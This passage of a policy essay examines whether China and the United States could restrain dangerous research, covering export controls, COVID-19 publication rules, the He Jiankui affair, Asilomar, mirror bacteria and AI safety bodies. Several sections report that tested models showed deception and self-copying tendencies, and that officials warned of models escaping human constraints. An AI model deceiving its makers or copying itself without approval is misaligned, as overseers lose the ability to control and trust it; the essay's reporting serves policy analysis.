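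The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list as of early December 2026. The public had until 15 November to comment, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer any listed technology abroad, even if the deal is already under way. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed.

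Six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). This speed suggests that officials mainly want to know what is leaving the country, at least for now.

Officials had discussed much stricter measures that summer. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Officials also considered covering open-weight models as well as closed ones, and making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak Chinese companies' model technology, RANE reported. If officials later wanted stricter control, they could stop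 issuing the open-source licences automatically, without creating a new system. They would also have advance notice of a release, which American officials might well not have.

Even strict export controls would not stop anyone in China from doing the research. The catalogue has usually protected industries in which China leads. Its July 2025 revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* takes as a sign that China was confident of its lead in them. The ban on exporting malicious-code methods is more plausibly a safety measure, and the commerce ministry presents it as one, but a Chinese laboratory could still develop those methods.

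### Papers on the origin of COVID-19

The Covid-19 pandemic provides the best evidence that the Chinese state can restrain publication across many institutions at once. In April 2020, CNN reported that papers on the origin of the virus needed central government approval before researchers could submit them to a journal. CNN based its report on notices that Fudan University in Shanghai and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted online and then removed.

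According to the notices, a university's academic committee had to review the paper first. The university then sent it to the education ministry's science department, which forwarded it to a task force under the State Council, China's cabinet. The authors could submit the paper only after the task force replied. Papers on other aspects of COVID-19 faced a lighter check by the university.

Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained later that year support this account and show that the controls went beyond universities. A February notice at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention required staff to get approval for publications and barred them from sharing data or samples with outsiders. A March order from the State Council's task force put publication under central coordination and threatened to hold people accountable if they published without permission and caused serious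 social harm.

These orders seem to have had an effect. Chinese scientists took swabs at the Huanan market in Wuhan from January 2020, but they did not publish a full analysis, even as a preprint, until February 2022. The researchers may have had other reasons for the delay, but two years is a long time for such important data when scientists were publishing other papers on the virus within weeks.

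The controls also failed once, early in the Covid-19 outbreak. On 3 January 2020 the national health commission told laboratories not to publish information about the new disease without authorisation. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, sequenced the virus two days later. On 11 January he let Edward Holmes, a colleague at the University of Sydney, post the sequence online. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day, but scientists around the world already had the sequence and were using it to design tests and vaccines.

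A similar order could probably delay AI papers on an easily recognised subject, such as attacks on a particular type of encryption. It would work less well for training methods, because thousands of people can work on them and officials could easily miss an important paper, as they might have missed the 2014 paper on attention. Papers on the origin of the virus were easier to control because relatively few groups had samples that could reveal where it came from, and a university administrator could recognise such a paper from its title.

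The motive was different too. Officials presented the rules partly as a way to ensure accuracy, but the virus's origin was politically embarrassing, and publishing the data would have helped scientists everywhere. The case shows that the state will use its power over publication when its reputation is at stake. It is much weaker evidence that the state would restrict publication to prevent a future danger, especially if Chinese companies stood to gain from the research.

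### The He Jiankui affair

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had altered a gene in the embryos to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited implanting embryos used in such research, but officials said they learned of the experiment from the news.

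Investigators in Guangdong reported two months later that He had paid for the project with money he raised himself, used a forged ethics approval and deliberately evaded supervision. He had been on unpaid leave from the university since February 2018. He had recruited eight couples, one of which dropped out. A second woman was already pregnant with a third edited child.

The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. At the end of that year, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his collaborators. China approved a national science ethics committee in 2019, made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime from March 2021, and later wrote the general ethics rules described above.

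These changes would make it riskier to repeat He's experiment, but the weaknesses he exploited would also affect oversight of AI research. His project needed a small team, private money and medical staff willing to cooperate. A training run on a few chips needs even less, and it involves no patients, clinics or births that could reveal it. The ethics committees still depend on researchers to describe their work honestly.

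He Jiankui had returned from the United States in 2012 under a programme to recruit overseas talent, and Shenzhen had set up his university as an experiment in looser management. Chinese cities offer this kind of independence to attract ambitious scientists, and he used it to do something the national government had ruled out. It would be unfair to blame the whole policy for one man's deception.

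The affair can also be read more favourably for the state. Few scientists are likely to repeat He Jiankui's experiment after seeing him go to prison, and no other births of gene-edited babies have come to light in China. Such deterrence could work for AI if the government clearly defined a forbidden experiment and proved that someone had done it. It would be much less useful if a single hidden experiment could cause irreversible harm.

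### Travel limits on AI researchers

Chinese officials can also make it harder for researchers to take their knowledge abroad. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless the trip was urgent. Anyone who went was supposed to report their plans and brief officials afterwards. The newspaper also reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had declined an invitation to that February's AI summit in Paris. In March *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

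Both reports relied on unnamed people, and no official order has become public. The reports are plausible, because many Chinese public employees already have to hand in their passports or get permission to travel. But they mainly concern company founders and staff, and there is little direct evidence of special limits on researchers at BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory or university AI groups. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua University, spoke about AI safety at an event in Paris, so China did not keep everyone away.

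A travel limit would restrain research mainly by stopping researchers from moving to a foreign university to escape a ban. It does not stop experiments inside China, and it could do nothing about researchers who had already left. About half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China (Yu 2026, *China's Approach to AI*), and a large share of that half have built their careers abroad.

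### Why control may fail

Chinese cities and provinces compete with one another for AI companies and researchers. Yu sums up the official approach with the slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Local governments invest in the sectors that national plans favour and try to attract people who can make those investments profitable. Luong and Arnold report that local governments began to put hundreds of billions of yuan into AI after the central government issued its 2017 AI plan. The provincial government and the industry ministry set up a base for speech technology in Hefei with a fund of 5 billion yuan.

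A city that had spent heavily on an institute would have good reason to interpret a safety order narrowly. Under the AI ethics rules, it might also choose the experts who review the institute's riskiest projects. If it did stop the work, other local governments could hire the researchers. The central government could prevent this by issuing the same order everywhere and punishing officials who ignored it, as it has done on matters it considers vital. But few officials understand AI research, so inspectors might find it hard to tell whether a city was complying.

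Cities have also promised scientists freedom to recruit them. An institute built around one returning scientist, as BIGAI was built around Zhu Songchun, would be badly damaged if that scientist left in protest. Officials can still override such scientists, but doing so often would make it harder to recruit others. I expect officials to save direct orders for projects that their superiors have specifically named.

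Researchers can also move to companies, as several did after WuDao. They then no longer depend on the city's budget, but the Chinese state still has power over them, because companies are subject to the same laws and many have Party committees. Luong and Arnold found that some industry associations even help bring Party officials into private companies' management. But the government would need to give the company a similar order, and it would probably be more reluctant because of the jobs and exports at stake.

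The largest obstacle is that China's leaders want rapid progress in AI. Chen and Gu (2026) set out the official position that August in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the Party-run *Global Times*. They celebrated Kimi K3's open release, but two months later the draft export controls put models of that size among those that might need a licence. They also cited government guidelines that call for monitoring AI technology, warning of risks early and preparing for emergencies. The guidelines present safety as a condition for faster development, and officials with targets for both are likely to find growth easier to measure than safety.

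### Official warnings about loss of control

Some recent statements suggest that the leadership is taking extreme risks more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

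The essay matters because officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the Party considers important and safe to say. It could help an institute's director turn down a project on safety grounds, or help a ministry propose a limit. But it is not an order and doesn't specify which experiments a laboratory should stop.

In the same month, the state planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. If those standards applied during training, they could fill the gap between ethics review of a project's purpose and the rules on public services, which apply once people can use the result. But no draft AI law reached the legislature in 2023 or 2024, although the State Council had put one on its legislative agenda for both years. In its new announcement, the agency gave no threshold for training compute and did not say whether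 research would be exempt, as it is from the generative AI measures.

These warnings are evidence of concern, but I give more weight to the government's decision in October to adopt nearly automatic licences for powerful open models when it could have slowed their release. The concern might still grow quickly. A serious accident in China would probably change policy more than further essays would, since the government strengthened its rules on gene editing only after a scandal.

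No AI project at a Chinese university or state-backed institute is publicly known to have been stopped because officials thought it was too dangerous. The state has, however, interfered with AI products for political reasons. In February 2023, for example, a Chinese chatbot called ChatYuan went offline within days of its launch, with a notice that it had broken unspecified rules. But ChatYuan was a public service from a company, and the state already had long experience of censoring such services.

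The lack of a known case doesn't prove there has never been one. Party instructions are usually internal, and a director who dropped a project after a phone call would have little reason to announce it. The 2020 rule on COVID-19 papers became public only because two universities posted it on their websites. If officials have already quietly held back a dangerous AI project, the Chinese government would struggle to get credit for it abroad.

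## Scientists as a source of warnings and restraint

Scientists can withhold a dangerous result without waiting for officials to recognise the danger. If scientists with more academic freedom are more willing to warn the public and criticise one another's projects, that freedom should make restraint easier.

The record supports only part of this hypothesis. Free scientists have given many warnings about AI, but in any field they have seldom restrained their own research unless they had little to lose by stopping or a funder backed the decision.

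### What the Academic Freedom Index measures

The Academic Freedom Index (2026) rates countries from 0 to 1, using five indicators: freedom to research and teach without interference, freedom to exchange and publish findings, the autonomy of universities, the absence of surveillance and security forces on campus, and freedom of academic and cultural expression. Several experts on each country rate each indicator from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines the ratings, adjusts for experts who are habitually harsh or lenient, and gives each score a range of uncertainty. The latest edition covers the years up to 2025 and draws on 2,357 experts.

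The United States scored 0.40 for academic freedom in 2025, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Academic Freedom Index*. Amanda's data newsletter issue *Uh ... what's going on with academic freedom?* reports a 57% fall over ten years, which implies a score of about 0.93 in 2015. The US score is now close to those of Thailand and Bhutan. University autonomy fell especially fast, from 3.3 out of 4 in 2019 to 2.4 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. The Volkswagen Foundation, which helps fund the index, attributes the last drop mostly to coercive federal action.

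China is in the bottom tenth of countries. Shortly before the latest edition came out, Isabelle Feng, vice-president of the think tank Asia Centre, cited a score of 0.07 in *Le Monde*, which put China 172nd of 179. Scores from different editions are only roughly comparable, but the gap between China and the United States is far too large for that to affect the comparison. The autonomy of Chinese universities has declined since 2010, when the State Council began a ten-year education strategy, according to Index on Censorship.

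These scores are a poor guide to AI labs in particular. The experts judge a country's universities as a whole, so the index does not cover BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory. A ban on teaching about gender can lower the American score even if it does not affect computer scientists. The index does not count a shortage of chips as a lack of freedom. It also does not distinguish well between good and bad reasons for interference, so a sensible ban on a dangerous training experiment might lower a country's score.

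The index's compilers also find that countries with more autonomous universities tend to give individual scholars more freedom (a correlation of 0.91). This fits the view that autonomy protects people who might give unwelcome warnings. However, experts from the same pool rate both indicators, and their general opinion of a country may influence both ratings. The index does not record whether scholars used their freedom to warn anyone.

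### Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

The best-known case of scientists restraining their own research began in July 1974. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

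The pause seems to have held. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists from the United States and a dozen other countries, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, including some that used genes from highly dangerous microbes. In June 1976 NIH turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded.

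Biologists had good reasons to comply. Few groups could do the experiments, and many of the scientists knew one another. Those who relied on NIH money risked losing it if they didn't comply. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and many participants feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they didn't write their own. The weakened bacteria also allowed them to continue their experiments. Even so, competition could weaken compliance. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

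Biologists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. As Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) explain in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and the predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not eat them. Mirror bacteria could cause pandemics in people, animals and crops, and containment would probably fail.

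In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about these risks. Some of them had wanted to create mirror bacteria, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her work towards a mirror cell. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researcher still trying to make one, and they write that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should. Germany's biological safety committee examined the analysis and supported its main findings.

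The work these scientists halted was mostly still a plan. Mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, though a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce them sooner. Their clearest benefit would be a supply of mirror molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without a living cell. So almost nobody gives up a career or a product by agreeing to stop.

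Governments and funders have been slower to act. Cuéllar and colleagues want funders to promise not to pay for such research, so that researchers cannot find a willing one. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. Scientists also disagree about which earlier steps to rule out. That question is becoming more urgent because laboratories have already built several mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. A UN scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could let more people try to build a whole mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus.

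### Whether AI researchers would do the same

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror bacteria | New AI training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Few | None yet | Thousands |
| Cost of stopping | High, so most work soon resumed | Low | High |
| Main source of money | Public funders | Public and private funders | Companies, governments and universities |
| Ease of recognising the dangerous experiment | High | High for the final step, lower for earlier ones | Usually low |
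| Safer substitute | Weakened bacteria | Chemical synthesis | None that works in general |

AI training methods do not closely resemble either case. A biologist can give up work on mirror bacteria and continue her other research, but an AI researcher who stops working on training efficiency may have to leave her field, and thousands of others will continue the work. No single funder has the influence over AI that NIH had over American molecular biology.

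AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017 and endorsed 23 principles, including strict safety measures for systems that improve or copy themselves, but the principles did not stop any research.

Two years later, young researchers showed how easily one person can undo another's restraint. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce disinformation. That August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of donated cloud computing. They argued that the release would help researchers working on defences. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also tried to reproduce the model, but after talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to release his version. All three were free to choose, and one release was enough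 to make the weights public. OpenAI published the full model in November. GPT-2 did little harm, so Gokaslan and Cohen may well have been right, but someone could release a more dangerous model in the same way.

Scientists would have a better chance of restraining narrow projects that few people want. One example is deliberately training a model to copy itself across the internet and resist removal. This is fairly easy to describe, most academics have no need to do it, and safety researchers can study parts of the problem on isolated machines. An agreement would still need to come early. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Leading companies now use AI for much of the work of building new AI systems. People still approve that work, so the companies may not have violated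 the proposal as worded, but they have much more to lose from a strict reading than they did in 2024.

### How American scientists give warnings

A professor at an American university can warn the public directly. In March 2023 Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced a pause. Two months later many of the field's best-known scientists, including some in China, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

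Russell and Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee that July. Russell wanted a new agency that would license developers and could take unsafe systems off the market. Two senators proposed a licensing scheme in September, but Congress didn't enact it.

Academics had more effect in California, though they disagreed. A 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that it would hurt universities and open models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper on mirror life, to lead a study. Their final report in June 2025 recommended more openness from developers and protection for whistleblowers. Both became part of the frontier AI law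 that Newsom signed three months later.

The state law therefore came about two and a half years after the open letter, and it requires disclosure and safety plans but does not stop any research. Freedom of speech helped opponents of restraint as much as its supporters. This is not a defect, since Li had a reasonable point about universities, but it means that a country whose scientists speak freely may still not act on a warning it has clearly heard.

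### How Chinese scientists give warnings

In China, academics are often the main channel for policy ideas and advise senior leaders directly, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory, lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did the same in April 2025, at a session where Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

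A professor in Ohio has nothing like Zheng's access to national leaders. But the text of Zheng's lecture is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether he warned the leaders about anything, whether they ignored a warning, or whether he had much influence on Xi's remarks.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, an adviser to the State Council, chaired the expert committee that issued ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021. The norms said that AI should always remain under human control. Xue later signed international statements about extreme risks from AI. The norms helped make loss of control an acceptable subject in Chinese policy, but they did not create a way to stop a project.

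Some Chinese scientists also warn about AI in public. Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua and China's only Turing Award winner, told Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes more such warnings. Sixteen Chinese scientific associations jointly called in April 2026 for AI governance that guards against risks (Jiang, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*, 2026), though their appeal was mostly about principles.

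Yao's frankness has not harmed him. Xi had sent him a public letter of praise the month before his warning. But Yao warned about AI in general, and the leadership was beginning to treat safety as a legitimate concern. The same month Yao spoke, the Party's Central Committee set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety.

A warning about a current local problem is riskier. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements, and he died of Covid-19 five weeks later. But when He Jiankui announced his gene-edited babies in 2018, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment online within about a day, and officials soon took the same position. Chinese scientists can evidently speak out against a colleague the state does not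 want to protect. It is much less certain that a researcher could publicly call a city's prized AI project dangerous, and no one is known to have tried.

### Scientists' dialogues

The most regular contact between the two groups is at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao, Bengio, Russell and others began in Britain in October 2023. The scientists meet privately for a few days and then publish a statement. BAAI helped host the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, which produced the proposal about self-copying systems. The participants also wanted to rule out systems that seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. They met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

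No government or laboratory has adopted the Beijing list as a binding rule, but the dialogues have helped ideas spread between countries. Chinese experts watched Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, in November 2023. At BAAI's annual conference the following June, the American physicist Max Tegmark brought up the institutes on a panel, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about China having one. China launched its version eight months later.

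### Safety work at the Chinese labs

As early as 2019, BAAI worked with Peking University, Tsinghua and other partners to publish the *Beijing AI Principles*, under which developers should control risks and avoid a malicious race. BAAI now also tests models, as does Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues found that tests by these two institutes and a research academy under the industry ministry range from whether a model damages China's national image to whether it can help someone make dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

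Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, has compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear fusion and called safety a global public good, according to MERICS. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. A developer whose model crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, should add safeguards and limit who can use the model. If the model crosses a "red line", which marks a risk that nobody should accept, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

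They also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, deception, self-copying, and AI that does AI research without control. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception or self-copying. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

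AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step towards British and American practice. The laboratory used test software from Britain's AI Security Institute. But the results cover models from mid-2025, and the laboratory's own models have since become much more capable.

No publicly known rule or agreement binds the laboratory to its framework. No Chinese law requires a developer to stop at these thresholds, and the laboratory both runs the tests and interprets the results. It has not announced holding back any model because of them. Shanghai could make the framework binding by writing it into the laboratory's next funding contract. This would need no new law and would make the laboratory's budget depend on stopping at a red line.

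### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Chinese government appeared to be putting it forward as China's counterpart to the safety institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its Chinese name translates literally as a network, which is a better description. The founding members include:

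- Tsinghua and Peking universities
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- two research bodies under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Several Chinese groups had been competing to become the national institute, and forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. The strangest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had little to do with international AI policy. It supports industry associations and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industry's interests.

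In 2025, the association's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, although several of its members did. That October it still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. It had lent its name to a set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. DeepSeek had signed an earlier version in December 2024 but was missing from the new list of signatories.

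The association has since become more active in at least discussing testing. In July 2026 it brought more than 70 people to a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluating frontier models, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted the workshop. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher described a way to grade how well organisations manage safety. The hosts said the association would continue research on evaluation and promote safety standards.

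The agenda is broader than in 2025, but the association's members still did the work. There is no sign that the association can demand access to a company's unreleased model or delay a release, and the government has not given it a regulator's powers. For now, a Chinese laboratory that ignored its advice would probably suffer only embarrassment.

### BAAI on the Entity List

A month after the association's launch, the US Commerce Department put BAAI, a founding member, on the Entity List. The department alleged links to military modernisation, and BAAI replied that it was a private non-profit body. The dispute remains unresolved because the government published no detailed evidence that outsiders could assess. The allegation could be true even if BAAI's safety work is sincere.

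The listing still allows Americans to talk to BAAI, sign statements with its staff and discuss anything already public, because published research is generally outside the export rules. Unpublished material is harder to share. For example, an American university might have a set of tests for whether a model can help design a pathogen, which it keeps secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. If it wanted BAAI to run the tests on a Chinese model, its lawyers would have to work out whether sending the software required a licence. Many universities would probably refuse without waiting for the lawyers' answer.

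The listing therefore most discourages detailed joint testing, the kind of cooperation from which each side could learn something new. The Wire China reported that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks, and AI Frontiers expected a chilling effect because the boundaries for a technical subject are unclear. The effect is hard to measure because scientists rarely announce that they have declined an invitation.

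Contact continued. Bengio and Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, spoke at BAAI's conference in June 2025, though both work in Canada. People from the United States attended the association's 2026 workshop, even though BAAI is a member. But a cautious American official now has a reason to avoid the whole network, and a Chinese official can cite the listing as proof that joining safety dialogues earns an institute no goodwill from the US government.

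### Whether state-backed labs can speak for their government

None of these bodies can commit China to anything. The association says it represents China, and an official from the state planning agency has publicly confirmed that it has government backing, but its exact relationship to the government is still unclear. Zhou could promise how his own laboratory will behave if his funders agreed, but he couldn't make that promise for DeepSeek. An American professor in the same talks represents even fewer people and usually can't speak for her own university.

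The Chinese participants' closeness to power is nevertheless useful to foreign governments. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, is the association's main public spokesperson, and she is unlikely to propose something abroad that she knows the leadership would reject. When she or Xue supports a limit, it is probably open to discussion in Beijing. Her silence is less informative, because it might mean that she disagrees or only that she lacks permission to speak.

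Soviet germ-weapons research is a strong reason not to rely on such scientists' assurances alone. Soviet biologists attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting at about the time the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to make germ weapons. Foreign scientists learned little about it until a senior member defected in 1989. Most Soviet biologists probably knew nothing about the programme, so they could have given honest assurances that were worthless.

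State-backed scientists have sometimes been able to offer stronger evidence than their own assurances. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and university seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, so the Americans could record ground movements themselves. The academy could offer this because it had the Soviet leadership's approval, which a more independent body might not have received.

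The nearest equivalent in AI is a test that others can repeat. At the 2026 workshop, Yao argued for open methods and reproducible evaluations as a way to build trust. When Shanghai AI Laboratory reports that an open-weight model crossed a yellow line, a group at Berkeley can download the model and repeat the test. The laboratory's 2025 results are also more believable because they were unflattering to Chinese models as well as foreign ones. But the group cannot test a model that the laboratory has never released, and published weights don't show which experiments the laboratory decided not to run.
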